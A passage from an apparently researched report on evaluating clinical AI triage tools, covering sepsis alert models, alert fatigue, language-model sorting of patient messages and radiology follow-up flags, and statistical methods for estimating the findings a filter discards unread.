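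Routing fails when the software does not correctly track who is doing what. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) describes a reminder to check patients' home medicines that went off if a doctor opened the list before the pharmacist had finished with it. Good routing may speed up treatment. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (2026), a systematic review, includes a randomised trial in which an emergency department flagged suspected sepsis and automatically notified a pharmacist. The median time from arrival to antibiotics fell from 3.0 hours to 2.3. The trial tested the flag and the notification together against standard care, so how much of the gain came from notifying the pharmacist is unknown.

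### Counting alerts for each case of sepsis

The positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that have the condition. Dividing 1 by this value gives the number of flagged cases that clinicians must review to find one true case. In the earlier example of 10,000 scans, the positive predictive value was about 9%, or about 11 flagged scans for each true case.

The first version of Epic's sepsis model did little better, in patients among whom sepsis was much more common. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis. The area under the curve (AUC) was 0.63. This is the probability that a patient who develops sepsis scores higher than one who does not, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The review *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive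 Care Medicine* (2025) gives the model's sensitivity as 33% and its positive predictive value as 12%.

These figures imply that about 70 of every 1,000 stays involved sepsis. The model flagged 23 of them and missed 47, and it also flagged about 170 stays without sepsis. Clinicians therefore had to review about eight flagged stays to find one case. Hospital Pharmacy Europe reports a much higher estimate from the same study, 109 patients evaluated for each case. Estimates can differ this much when one is calculated per stay and the other per alert.

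Epic had reported better results. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the researchers did not think Epic's analysis was wrong, but they considered the billing codes Epic used to define sepsis too imprecise. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input, so it could give a high score to a patient a doctor was already treating.

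### The second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022 that hospitals can train on their own records. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, according to the company, while more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the first version. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested the new version on 227,091 patient encounters. To compare health systems, they set each one's threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

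| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value, counting each encounter once | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Flagged encounters per case | 8 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Alerts per case of sepsis within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| Alerts per case of sepsis within 4 hours | 69 | 60 | 24 | 43 |
| Median warning before sepsis | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |

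The new version did better than the old one at every site. The old version's positive predictive value was between 7% and 14%. But a hospital can't copy another's threshold. With Emory's threshold of 37, Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of cases.

The 60% sensitivity figure also leaves out some patients. The model's scores are unreliable in the first hour if no blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without one. These patients made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. Counting them as missed would lower sensitivity at Michigan from 60% to 42%. The study also counted a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians eventually ordered cultures and antibiotics, so cases that neither the model nor the clinicians recognised were not counted as misses.

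A lower threshold catches more patients but produces many more false alerts. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the new version in shadow mode, with its scores hidden from clinicians, at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham. At a threshold of 9, it caught 82% of cases with a positive predictive value of 11%. In less than six months, it would have flagged about 42,000 of 198,494 encounters, finding 4,800 cases and missing about 1,000.

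The AUC in that study was 0.89, but two-thirds of the encounters were emergency visits by people who went home, and the model could easily tell most of them from patients with sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUC was 0.75. It was also 0.75 for scores from before a clinician first ordered a lactate test, often a sign that someone already suspects sepsis. The model is therefore worse at identifying sepsis when a warning would be most useful.

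### What silencing repeats can hide

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the new version without local training on 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area. When they counted each stay once, there were 6 false alerts for every true one. They then checked, for each hour, whether the patient's highest score in the past two hours was above the threshold and whether sepsis followed within eight hours. By this count, there were 24 false alerts for every true one, and the AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.62.

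When Tuttle and colleagues silenced further alerts for eight hours after each alert, the AUC fell to 0.53, barely better than chance. They think this is because patients who later develop sepsis often set off false alarms early in their stay. If a patient triggers a false alarm at 8 a.m. and develops an infection at 11, the software holds back every warning until 4 p.m. Dutta and colleagues cite evidence that each hour of delay in treating sepsis is associated with a 4% increase in mortality.

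The drop to 0.53 may exaggerate the harm. If silenced scores count as negative, hours after an alert are not counted as correct detections, even though the clinician has already been warned about the patient. But silencing does not make the remaining alerts more accurate. Wong, Currey and colleagues simulated the same eight-hour rule and found far fewer alerts, but the positive predictive value was still low. A hospital could reduce the risk of missed findings by allowing an alert during the silent period if the score rises sharply.

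### Whether sepsis alerts help patients

None of these three 2026 studies measured whether Epic's new version improves patients' health. The evidence for rival systems is more encouraging, though much of it comes from non-randomised studies. The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) monitored about 590,000 patients at five hospitals. According to *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on its alerts within three hours. But clinicians may respond fastest on well-staffed wards or when a patient's illness is obvious, so the alerts may not explain the whole difference.

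The systematic review of internal medicine also covers a randomised trial of a machine-learning alert at a hospital in Thailand. The share of sepsis patients who received antibiotics within an hour rose from 60% to 68%, but the median time to antibiotics fell only from 50 to 46 minutes. *From AUC to Action* (Kshatri, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 22 studies in emergency departments that found 19% lower mortality with sepsis alerts of various kinds. An alert with many false alarms can therefore still be useful if clinicians keep responding to it.

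### Alert fatigue

Alert fatigue is the loss of attention that sets in when clinicians receive many alerts, most of which need no action. They begin to dismiss alerts out of habit, including the occasional one that matters. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) describes a survey of British hospitals in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts a shift reported less vigilance and more overrides than those who received fewer than 10. Because the survey collected nurses' own reports at a single point in time, it can't show that the alerts caused the difference.

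Researchers usually measure alert fatigue by the override rate, the share of alerts that clinicians dismiss without following the advice. Most of the figures are for alerts from simple drug rules, not machine-learning models. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* (2025) gives a median override rate of 87% for drug-interaction warnings, ranging from 49% to 96% across health systems.

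An override can also be a sensible decision. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025), clinicians overrode 742 of 1,243 alerts (60%) about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. In 88% of these overrides, they said they would measure the blood pressure again, review the chart or talk to the patient. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) studied alerts about painkillers for patients whose genes slow the breakdown of those drugs. Clinicians overrode 60% of the alerts when the patient had taken such a drug before, but 4% when the patient had not. They may have reasoned that a patient who had tolerated the drug once would tolerate it again.

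Hospitals can remove many alerts without necessarily losing important ones. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes a medical centre that sent 48 alerts per admission, 92% of which (about 44) reviewers later judged clinically insignificant. The centre redesigned the system and cut the volume by 75%, or about 36 alerts per admission. The cut could have kept every useful alert, but only if all the alerts removed were insignificant.

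### Sorting patients' messages

Patient messages also arrive continuously, and a language model can label them by urgency. *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested six models on 300 questions from a medical advice website. The models had to choose between self-care, a routine appointment, urgent review by a clinician within 24 to 48 hours, and emergency care.

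Zhou and Li then simulated a filter that accepts a label when two models agree and otherwise passes the message to a person. This resembles the agreement signal used for deferral, but it compares two different models instead of repeated runs of one. The five pairs disagreed on 32% to 43% of messages. The table gives the range across pairs for the messages on which the two models agreed.

| Label from both models | Number of messages | Share correct |
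|---|---|---|
| Self-care | 47–75 | 91–98% |
| Routine appointment | 35–61 | 54–63% |
| Urgent review | 57–66 | 24–27% |
| Emergency | 18–28 | 45–56% |

A filter that accepted only "self-care" labels would handle 16% to 25% of the messages and get one to seven of them wrong. When a pair agreed on "urgent review", the label was wrong about three-quarters of the time. Because the test set held only 26 emergencies, at least six in ten of the wrong "urgent" labels in every pair must have gone to people who needed less urgent care. These overcautious labels add to the review burden but do not hide a finding.

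Some of the other errors were dangerous. The four best models each sent between 11 and 17 of the 26 emergencies to emergency care and labelled the rest "urgent review", so a patient with a suspected heart attack could wait up to two days. None of the four labelled an emergency as self-care or a routine appointment, but the sample was small. A model that made this mistake in 11% of emergencies would still have a one-in-twenty chance of never making it in a sample of 26.

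The labels used as correct answers are uncertain, because two researchers set them without a clinician's review. They started from another language model's labels and changed 38% of them. One example they gave the models was a message about a girl who had turned pale and stopped responding on four occasions. They labelled it "routine appointment", apparently because her scans were normal, but a clinician might well disagree. The six models were also small or inexpensive, so newer models may do better.

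The required answer format can also affect how many emergencies a model misses. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which language models underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies when they had to pick from a list of options. In an earlier study by the same team, GPT-5.2 and two Gemini models recognised an asthma emergency every time when they answered freely, but at most 24% of the time when they had to choose a letter. Two Claude models had no such problem. In the new study, free text helped the smallest of three models and seemed to hurt the other two. A hospital's filter needs a fixed label for each message, so a test of the same model in free conversation may not predict what the filter will miss.

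### Finding follow-up recommendations that nobody acted on

A filter can also catch findings that a hospital has failed to follow up. In 2013 a 58-year-old man had a chest CT in the emergency department of Parkland Health, a public health system in Dallas. The scan showed a worrying spot on his lung that needed another check in three months, but nobody told his primary care doctor. He returned 18 months later with widespread cancer and died within two months. Parkland Health's *2024 Application Summary for John M. Eisenberg Patient Safety and Quality Award* (2024) describes this case as the origin of the health system's follow-up programme.

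Since 2018, Parkland's radiologists have inserted a standard phrase into a report when a patient needs further imaging. The phrase puts the patient on a list for staff to contact. If the radiologist writes the recommendation in ordinary words and forgets the phrase, the patient never reaches the list. According to AuntMinnie's *Use ChatGPT-4 to extract additional imaging recs in radiology reports*, more than 10% of radiology reports recommend further imaging, and patients complete between 29% and 77% of these recommendations.

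Alex Treacher and colleagues at Parkland built a second check with Llama-3 70B, a language model from Meta. The model reads the radiologist's report, decides whether it recommends further imaging, and extracts the type of scan, the timing and the reason. The researchers refined the instructions on 1,000 reports without retraining the model. Morton's *AI accurately flags follow-up imaging recommendations* says they then compared it with the standard phrase on 10,000 randomly chosen reports and ran it in shadow mode for three months.

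| | Reports | Found by the standard phrase | Found by the language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test sample | 10,000 | 83 | 513 |
| Shadow mode | 120,000 | 1,145 | 9,600 |

The 513 are correct flags, but the 9,600 include false alarms. If the true share of recommendations was the same in both rows, about 6,200 of the 9,600 were correct and 3,400 were not. Parkland's earlier test on 1,000 studies supports this estimate, since its specificity of 96.7% would produce about 3,800 false alarms in 120,000 reports. The test also gave a sensitivity of 99.3%. No whole number of misses gives that figure if, as Parkland Health says, only 100 of the studies had a finding to detect, so it is best read as very few misses in a small sample.

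The extracted details were right 94% of the time. An error in these details can matter as much as a missed flag, because if the model lists a patient for a scan in twelve months instead of three, the scan may come too late. The model also reads only the report, so it can't identify anything the radiologist didn't notice or write down.

Missed recommendations do less harm here than in a filter that suppresses alerts. The model works alongside the standard phrase, so a patient whose recommendation the radiologist has tagged stays on the list even if the model misses it. False alarms take up staff time, since a nurse reviews each case before anyone contacts the patient.

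The shadow-mode run did not affect patients' care, so it can't establish that the model led to more scheduled scans, although Radiology Business' *Large language model reads radiologists' notes to flag patients for follow-up imaging* reports that it did. Treacher and colleagues say that further research must determine whether the flags lead to completed scans or better diagnoses. Parkland's results with manual tagging suggest that missed follow-up could leave serious disease undetected. Of 256 cases that its staff followed to an outcome in 2024, 11 turned out to be cancer and 8 needed surgery.

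Staff capacity may be the larger problem. At the rate seen in the shadow-mode run, the model would flag about 38,000 reports a year, whereas Parkland's staff closed 827 cases in 2022. Many of the flagged patients would get their scans without help, but the hospital would still need a way to decide which of the others to call first.

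## Measuring what a filter misses

A hospital that judges a filter only by the cases its clinicians read will conclude that the filter misses almost nothing, because any findings it missed are in the scans it set aside unread. Those scans have no report for a colleague to check later, as there would be if a radiologist had read the scan and overlooked a tumour.

In the earlier example of 10,000 scans, the filter flags 95 of the 100 diseased patients and sets aside the other 5. Radiologists read the flagged scans and confirm 95 cases. The hospital knows of no other cases, so the filter's sensitivity appears to be 100%. If one of the other five returns with symptoms, the figure drops to 99%, still above the true 95%. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes this error as partial verification bias, which arises when only patients with a positive result get the definitive test.

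To measure what a filter misses, a hospital needs another source of information about the discarded cases. It can test the filter on cases that clinicians read before the filter existed, run the filter in shadow mode while clinicians still read every case, re-read a sample of discarded cases, or wait for later diagnoses.

### Gross, net and adjusted misses

Old cases are the quickest source of data because the readings and diagnoses already exist. In *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026) used 114,229 screening mammograms that radiologists at the University of California, San Francisco had read between 2006 and 2023. In 864 cases, the woman had a confirmed breast cancer within 12 months. Radiologists had recalled 716 of these women for further tests and missed the other 148.

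The researchers scored every mammogram with Mirai, an open-source model that estimates the risk of breast cancer within a year. They then worked out what would have happened if nobody had read the mammograms with low scores. At a threshold of 0.20, radiologists would have read 75% fewer mammograms, and the 85,220 unread ones would have included 223 cancers. Bernstein and colleagues define three rates, all of which divide by the number of unread mammograms:

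- The gross false omission rate counts every cancer among them. It is 223 / 85,220, or 0.26%, and is the same as the false omission rate in the earlier example.
- The net false omission rate counts only the cancers that radiologists had caught. There were 141 of these, which gives 0.17%. Radiologists had missed the other 82 anyway.
- The adjusted net false omission rate also gives credit for extra cancers that radiologists might find among the mammograms they still read.

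Radiologists had missed 66 cancers among the mammograms that scored above 0.20. They might find some of these if they had fewer mammograms to read, if cancer was more common among them, or if they knew that the software had not ruled them out. If they found 30% of the 66, the adjusted rate would be

(141 − 0.30 × 66) / 85,220 = 0.14%

which corresponds to 121 additional missed cancers.

The adjusted rate is negative when the expected gains exceed the losses, so it is a balance and not a true probability. A programme with an adjusted rate of zero would still miss cancers in some women that it catches today, but it would find the same number of additional cancers in other women.

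### The assumption behind "no additional missed cancers"

Bernstein and colleagues also tried a stricter threshold of 0.05, which would cut the reading by 36%. It would set aside 49 cancers, 30 of which radiologists had caught. The researchers estimate that this would cause no additional missed cancers, but they assume that radiologists would find 30% of the 129 cancers they now miss among the mammograms they would still read. That is about 39 cancers, more than enough to offset the 30. If radiologists found only 10%, or about 13, the programme would miss about 17 more cancers than it does now.

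The study's counts show how many of these cancers radiologists would have to find at each threshold to keep the total number of misses the same.

| Threshold | Reading removed | Cancers set aside | Of these, caught by radiologists | Cancers missed among mammograms still read | Share of those needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 10% | 3 | 2 | 147 | 1% |
| 0.04 | 29% | 31 | 18 | 135 | 13% |
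| 0.05 | 36% | 49 | 30 | 129 | 23% |
| 0.09 | 53% | 109 | 65 | 104 | 63% |
| 0.20 | 75% | 223 | 141 | 66 | Impossible |

At the highest threshold, radiologists could find all 66 cancers and the programme would still miss 75 more than before.

Bernstein and colleagues chose 30% as an illustration and say that the true figure is unknown. Measuring it would require radiologists to read the same images with and without the filter. Reaching 23% may also be harder than it seems, because some of the 129 cancers may not have been visible on the mammogram. If half were invisible, radiologists would have to find nearly half of the rest.

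The filter would also reduce false alarms, a benefit that none of the three rates include. At the 0.05 threshold, 2,444 women without cancer would have avoided a recall, about a quarter of all false alarms in the study. Mirai was at a disadvantage because it analysed only standard two-dimensional images, while radiologists had three-dimensional ones for some women. The numbers come from one hospital and one model, and Bernstein and colleagues do not recommend either threshold. But any hospital with old readings and reliable follow-up can use their method to produce the same table for its own filter.

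### Shadow mode at Northwell Health

Old cases may not resemble a hospital's current patients or scanners. Testing software in shadow mode provides up-to-date evidence while clinicians still read every case. Northwell Health, a large US hospital network, used this method to test Aidoc's software for finding brain aneurysms, which are weak, bulging sections of artery that can burst. The software analysed 3,856 CT scans of the brain's blood vessels, and radiologists read the same scans without seeing its results. When the software and radiologists disagreed, specialist neuroradiologists decided which was right.

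According to Russo's *AI catches aneurysms hiding in brain scans*, the software found 55 aneurysms missing from the radiologists' reports, and radiologists found 30 that the software missed. The software also raised 46 false alarms. Imaging Technology News' *Real-World Study* (2026) gives a sensitivity of 84.6% for the software and 71.8% for radiologists, which implies that both found another 110 aneurysms.

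| | Radiologists reported an aneurysm | Radiologists did not |
|---|---|---|
| Software flagged it | 110 | 55 |
| Software did not flag it | 30 | Unknown |

Northwell tested the software as an aid to radiologists, but the results also show how it would perform as a filter. If radiologists had read only the flagged scans, they would have missed the 30 aneurysms that they alone had found. The net false omission rate would be about 0.8% of unflagged scans, far too high for rule-out in most hospitals. Shadow mode can measure this rate because a radiologist reads every scan.

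The gross rate at Northwell could not be measured, because the specialists reviewed only the scans on which the software and the radiologist disagreed, fewer than 4% of the total. If both overlooked an aneurysm, they agreed that the scan was normal and no specialist looked at it.

The software found 55 aneurysms beyond the 140 that radiologists reported, a 39% increase that holds however many others went undetected. But the study calculated both sensitivities as shares of the 195 known aneurysms, so both are too high if there were others.

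### Estimating what both readers missed

Capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to count animals they cannot see, can also give a rough estimate of the number of hidden aneurysms at Northwell. To estimate the number of fish in a lake, for example, ecologists catch and mark some, release them, and then check what share of a second catch has marks.

The software found 110 of the 140 aneurysms that radiologists reported, or 79%. Suppose it also found 79% of those the radiologists missed. The 55 it found would then be 79% of a total of 70, which leaves 15 that neither found. The general formula multiplies the two groups that only one reader found and divides by the group that both found:

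missed by both ≈ (55 × 30) / 110 = 15

With 15 more aneurysms, the software's sensitivity would fall from 85% to 79%, and the radiologists' from 72% to 67%.

This calculation assumes that the software and the radiologists make errors independently. They probably don't, because a tiny or poorly imaged aneurysm is hard for both to find. If they tend to miss the same aneurysms, more than 15 are missing.

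The San Francisco mammograms show how large this effect can be, because follow-up revealed the cancers that Mirai and the radiologists had both missed. At the 0.20 threshold, both caught 575 cancers, radiologists alone caught 141 and Mirai alone caught 66. The formula predicts that both would miss 16 cancers, but they missed 82, about five times as many. If errors at Northwell overlapped as strongly, the software and the radiologists would both have missed about 75 aneurysms, and the software's sensitivity would be about 61%. The comparison is imperfect, since some of the 82 cancers may have grown after the mammogram and so not been visible on it. But it suggests that the estimate of 15 missed aneurysms is closer to a minimum than to a best guess.

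Another breast screening study, *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, also found overlapping errors. AI read each mammogram first and a human read it second. The human readers missed 45 cancers, and the AI had missed 32 of those. But the humans were responding to the AI's marks, so they may have missed some of these cancers because the AI had not marked them.

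Adding more readers reduces the number of missed findings that go uncounted, but a finding that every reader misses still goes uncounted. In *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, two radiologists and three programs checked 3,902 head scans for bleeding. Reviewers examined the 385 scans that at least one of the five had called positive and confirmed 176 bleeds, including 8 that both radiologists had missed. They did not examine the 3,517 scans that all five had called normal.

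Larger studies have the same weakness. AuntMinnie's *AANS* (2025) describes a test of different aneurysm software on 11,694 scans, in which radiologists or the software flagged 1,206 for review. Studies of language models that draft radiology reports can have the same problem. Mosaic Clinical Technologies' *Vision-Language Model-Powered Radiology Shows Gains in Detection and Efficiency in Research Study*, a company press release, covers 237,905 scans and X-rays. Experts reviewed a random subset of cases in which the model's draft, the original report or both mentioned a finding. The company reports that the models increased detection by about 40% on average, but the study could not identify findings absent from both texts.

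In its guidance on studies of diagnostic tests, the FDA advises against calculating sensitivity by checking only the cases where two tests disagree. The agency knows of no valid method that does this, even when the final check is perfect. In its hypothetical example, 51 of 220 patients have the disease. A new test and an older one agree on 211 patients, but both are wrong about 7 of them. If researchers check only the disagreements, the new test appears to find 45 of 46 diseased patients (98%), but it actually finds 44 of 51 (86%).

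The remedy is to check at least some of the cases on which the two agree. At Northwell, the specialists could have re-read a random sample of the roughly 3,600 scans that both had called normal.

### Re-reading a sample of discarded cases

Once a filter is in live use, there are no disagreements left to review, but a hospital can still have a clinician read a random sample of the discarded cases. Because misses are rare, a small audit will probably find none even if the filter is performing badly.

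If a share r of the discarded cases are misses, the chance that an audit of n cases includes at least one of them is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

At the stricter San Francisco threshold, r was 0.12%. An audit would need about 2,500 mammograms to have a 95% chance of including at least one miss. With 300, the chance is only about 30%.

A similar calculation gives an upper limit on the miss rate when an audit finds no misses. For an audit of n cases, the limit is about 3/n at 95% confidence. The last column of the table applies this limit to the 41,127 mammograms below the stricter threshold.

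| Cases re-read, no misses found | Highest plausible miss rate | Cancers that could be among 41,127 |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 411 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 123 |
| 2,500 | 0.12% | 49 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 12 |

If a filter discarded mammograms at random, 0.76% of the discarded mammograms would contain cancer, which is the prevalence in this group. An audit of 300 discarded cases that finds no cancer therefore cannot establish that the filter is better than chance. An audit of about 400 with the same result could, but it would not show that the filter is safe.

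A single miss is also too few to estimate the true rate precisely. Estimating a rate of 0.12% to within half its value would take about 15 misses, so auditors would have to re-read nearly 13,000 mammograms, almost a third of those the filter set aside.

These numbers assume that whoever re-reads a case will notice every cancer. In San Francisco, radiologists caught only 30 of the 49 cancers below the stricter threshold. If an audit's readers did equally well, they would find cancer at the net rate of 0.07% and need to re-read about 4,100 mammograms for a 95% chance of finding at least one. An audit by re-reading therefore measures something close to the net rate, while measuring the gross rate still requires later diagnoses.

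Readers may also do worse if they know the software has already judged a case normal, as may have happened in PRAIM, the German study by Eisemann and colleagues. A hospital can reduce this risk by mixing audited cases into the ordinary reading list without labelling them.

Laboratories that read cervical smears have long faced the same problem. New York State's Clinical Laboratory Evaluation Program (2016) proposed that laboratories re-examine at least 10% of gynaecological slides read as negative. The sample would be random but would have to include patients at higher risk of cervical cancer, and these slides would count towards staff workload limits. In the San Francisco study, a 10% audit at the stricter threshold would reduce the saving in reading from 36% to about 32%. It would find about three cancers over the study's 17 years, or one every six years.

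A hospital can find more misses by concentrating on cases just below the threshold. Park and colleagues suggest reviewing these cases as a safeguard in retinal screening. There was one cancer for every 420 San Francisco mammograms that scored between 0.04 and 0.05, compared with one for every 3,800 that scored 0.02 or less. But an audit with very few low-scoring cases gives a poor estimate of the overall rate of misses and will rarely detect a cancer that the model confidently called normal.

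### Waiting for later diagnoses

Some patients whose disease was missed are eventually diagnosed, and a cancer registry can link the diagnosis to the discarded scan. MASAI used interval cancers in this way. Registries can measure the gross rate because they reveal misses that no reader noticed, but only after months or years.

The largest example comes from Norway's national breast screening programme, in which two radiologists read each mammogram and women attend every two years. In *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations*, Hovda, Larsen and colleagues (2025) applied a version of the Vara software to examinations from 2004 to 2021 and simulated a filter that set aside the 70% of examinations with the lowest scores.

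| | Total | Set aside by the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 5,977 | 107 (1.8%) |
| Interval cancers | 1,812 | 625 (34.5%) |
| All cancers | 7,789 | 732 (9.4%) |

The net false omission rate is 107 out of about 712,000 unread mammograms, or one in 6,700. The gross rate is one in 970. A study without follow-up would have found that the filter missed fewer than 2% of cancers, but it actually set aside more than 9%. Most of the difference is cancers that double reading also missed, so the programme's sensitivity would have fallen only from 76.7% to 75.3%.

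The adjusted rate also looks better than it did in San Francisco. To offset the 107 lost cancers, radiologists would need to find 9% of the interval cancers among the mammograms they still read. The highest-scoring 3% of mammograms included 344 interval cancers, and both radiologists had judged 226 of these negative, so radiologists may well be able to find some of them at screening. But it is unclear how many were visible, because a cancer diagnosed 20 months after a screen may not have existed when the mammogram was taken.

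The gross rate depends on how long researchers wait. Researchers in Norway counted cancers for two years, and those in San Francisco for one. A longer wait reveals more of the slow-growing cancers that a filter missed, but it also includes more cancers that no one could have detected.

Researchers can also lose track of patients. Bernstein and colleagues excluded women without at least 12 months of imaging follow-up in the same health system, whereas a national registry can record a diagnosis made at another hospital. For some diseases, follow-up is a poor substitute for a definitive test. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of lung scans for blood clots in which 131 patients had normal or nearly normal results. The definitive test was done in 57 of them, and for the other 74 the researchers relied on the absence of a clot during follow-up. A scan that missed a small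 clot would have counted as correct if the clot dissolved without treatment.

### Weighing misses by the harm they do

These rates count each miss equally, although some misses are far more serious than others. In the Stockholm PLUS study of lung screening in women at high risk, software analysed 990 CT scans. *The Stockholm Pilot study for Lung cancer Screening (Stockholm PLUS)* reports that the software missed or underrated suspicious lesions in 29 cases, a false negative rate of 14%. None of the 29 was among the lung cancers treated by the end of the study, and under newer criteria all 29 counted as negative. These misses may therefore have done little harm, although few of the 990 women had cancer and some of the 29 lesions could still prove dangerous.

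The Norwegian results are less reassuring. Of the 107 screen-detected cancers that the filter would have discarded, 91 were invasive. They were somewhat smaller than those with the highest scores (median 10 mm compared with 13 mm), but 16 had spread to the lymph nodes. Both radiologists had rated 12 of the 107 as at least moderately suspicious, so not all the cancers the filter would have discarded were subtle.

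How much harm is acceptable also depends on why the patient was tested. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Breast Vision Pathology Foundation Model for Real-world Clinical Utility*, tested a model that reads microscope slides of breast tissue. They write that it could "safely" exclude 76.9% of the negative biopsies from review, with a negative predictive value of 95.3%. Nearly one in 20 of the excluded biopsies was therefore malignant, about 40 times the gross rate at San Francisco's stricter threshold. Patients have a biopsy because a doctor already suspects cancer, and a false negative could wrongly end the investigation.

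A hospital could give more harmful errors more weight, as in Chow's rule for deferral. Bernstein and colleagues object that such weights are hard to define and harder to justify. But simply counting missed cancers also assigns weights, because it treats a slow-growing tumour and an aggressive one as equally important. A hospital can avoid setting exact weights by reporting misses separately by type and stage. Bernstein and colleagues partly do this by repeating their analysis for invasive cancers alone.

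### Differences between patients and changes over time

A filter's error rate can be acceptable overall but high for some group of patients. At Northwell, the software found 18 additional aneurysms among inpatients, with 7 false alarms. Among outpatients it found 4 additional aneurysms, with more false alarms than aneurysms. Russo reports that one of the network's medical information officers suggested the software has more opportunities to help with inpatient and emergency scans because they are more complex.

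In Norway, the software's AUC for all cancers ranged from 0.90 to 0.94 across ten screening centres. It was 0.93 for mammograms from Siemens machines and 0.90 for those from GE and Philips. Only one centre used Philips machines, so the lower Philips figure could reflect the patients or radiologists there. Hospitals also need much larger audits to compare groups. If a clean audit of 2,500 cases gives enough assurance across all patients, a hospital needs 2,500 cases from each of five groups to have the same assurance for each.

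A filter's accuracy can also change after a hospital has tested it, a problem called drift. Suppose Mirai gives slightly lower scores to images from a new mammography machine, so that a mammogram that would have scored 0.07 now scores 0.05. If the threshold stayed at 0.05, the filter would set aside 82 of the San Francisco cancers instead of 49, an increase of two-thirds. The gross false omission rate would rise only from 0.12% to 0.16%, because the filter would also set aside many more healthy cases.

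For a random audit to have an 80% chance of detecting that change, the hospital would need to re-read roughly 150,000 discarded mammograms from before the new machine arrived and as many from afterwards. But the share of mammograms discarded would jump from 36% to 46%, which staff could notice within weeks without re-reading any scans. Such a jump does not prove that the filter is missing more cancers, since the patients may have changed, but it gives the hospital a reason to check. A model can also become less accurate while discarding the same share of cases, and then only audits or later diagnoses would reveal the problem.

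### When the reference labels are wrong

To count misses, researchers need to know which patients have the disease. When there are tens of thousands of cases, they often use software to extract the diagnoses from old radiology reports. The resulting labels repeat the radiologists' errors, so if a report omits a tumour, a filter that discards the scan is scored as correct. The software can also misread the report.

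Ghulam, Mittal and Ukwatta (2026), in *Cross-modal triage network*, show how misleading the results can be. They trained a model to sort chest X-rays into four levels of urgency, using the image and the referring doctor's reason for the request. The correct answers came from software that searched the reports for 14 findings and from fixed rules that assigned each one an urgency level.

The researchers measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance, penalizing larger disagreements more heavily. On 3,475 test X-rays, the model's agreement with the automated labels was 0.93. A radiologist then judged the urgency of 100 of these X-rays without seeing the model's output.

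| Comparison on the same 100 X-rays | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Model and automated labels | 0.88 |
| Model and radiologist | 0.14 |
| Radiologist and automated labels | 0.10 |

The model rated 29 of the 100 X-rays as less urgent than the radiologist did, usually by one level. In a ranked list, those patients could wait longer than the radiologist would want. The radiologist also disagreed with the labels, which suggests that the model had learned to reproduce unreliable ones.

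Another version of the model, given only the doctor's request, scored 0.94 against the labels, while a version given only the X-ray scored 0.45. The requests often name a suspected disease, and Ghulam and colleagues think the model learned to rely on these hints. The 0.94 score is so high that the requests may also have contained information from the finished reports.

The audit used only one radiologist, so it does not show how well two would have agreed with each other. The radiologist also did not see the doctor's request, which may explain some of the disagreement with a model that did. With 100 cases, neither of the two low scores differs reliably from chance. Despite these weaknesses, the result also undermines the study's comparison of patient groups. Agreement with the labels was above 0.87 for every sex, age and ethnic group, but this offers little reassurance if the labels are wrong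 for all of them.

Even occasional label errors can distort a false omission rate, because true misses are rare. In the example of 10,000 scans, the filter set aside 8,910 healthy patients and 5 diseased ones. If the labelling software wrongly marked 0.5% of the healthy patients as diseased, the hospital would count about 50 misses instead of 5. A clinician could correct this by reviewing the 50 apparent misses. It is much harder to correct the error of labelling a diseased patient healthy, because that patient could be anywhere among the other 8,865.

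## How triage changes the clinician's own judgement

Most simulations of triage, including those in the GEMINI, CoDoC and Seoul studies, reuse existing readings, so they assume that clinicians judge the remaining cases as they would without the filter. A live trial such as MASAI doesn't need this assumption, because its radiologists worked with triage in place and the results include any change in their behaviour.

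### When the model withholds a prediction

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption for deferral in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*. In an online survey, 259 clinicians from hospitals in nine US states decided how to treat patients with acute respiratory failure. The cause could be pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, any combination of these or none, so each patient required three treatment decisions. The 45 cases were based on real patients, and at least four physicians had reviewed each patient's record to establish the correct diagnosis.

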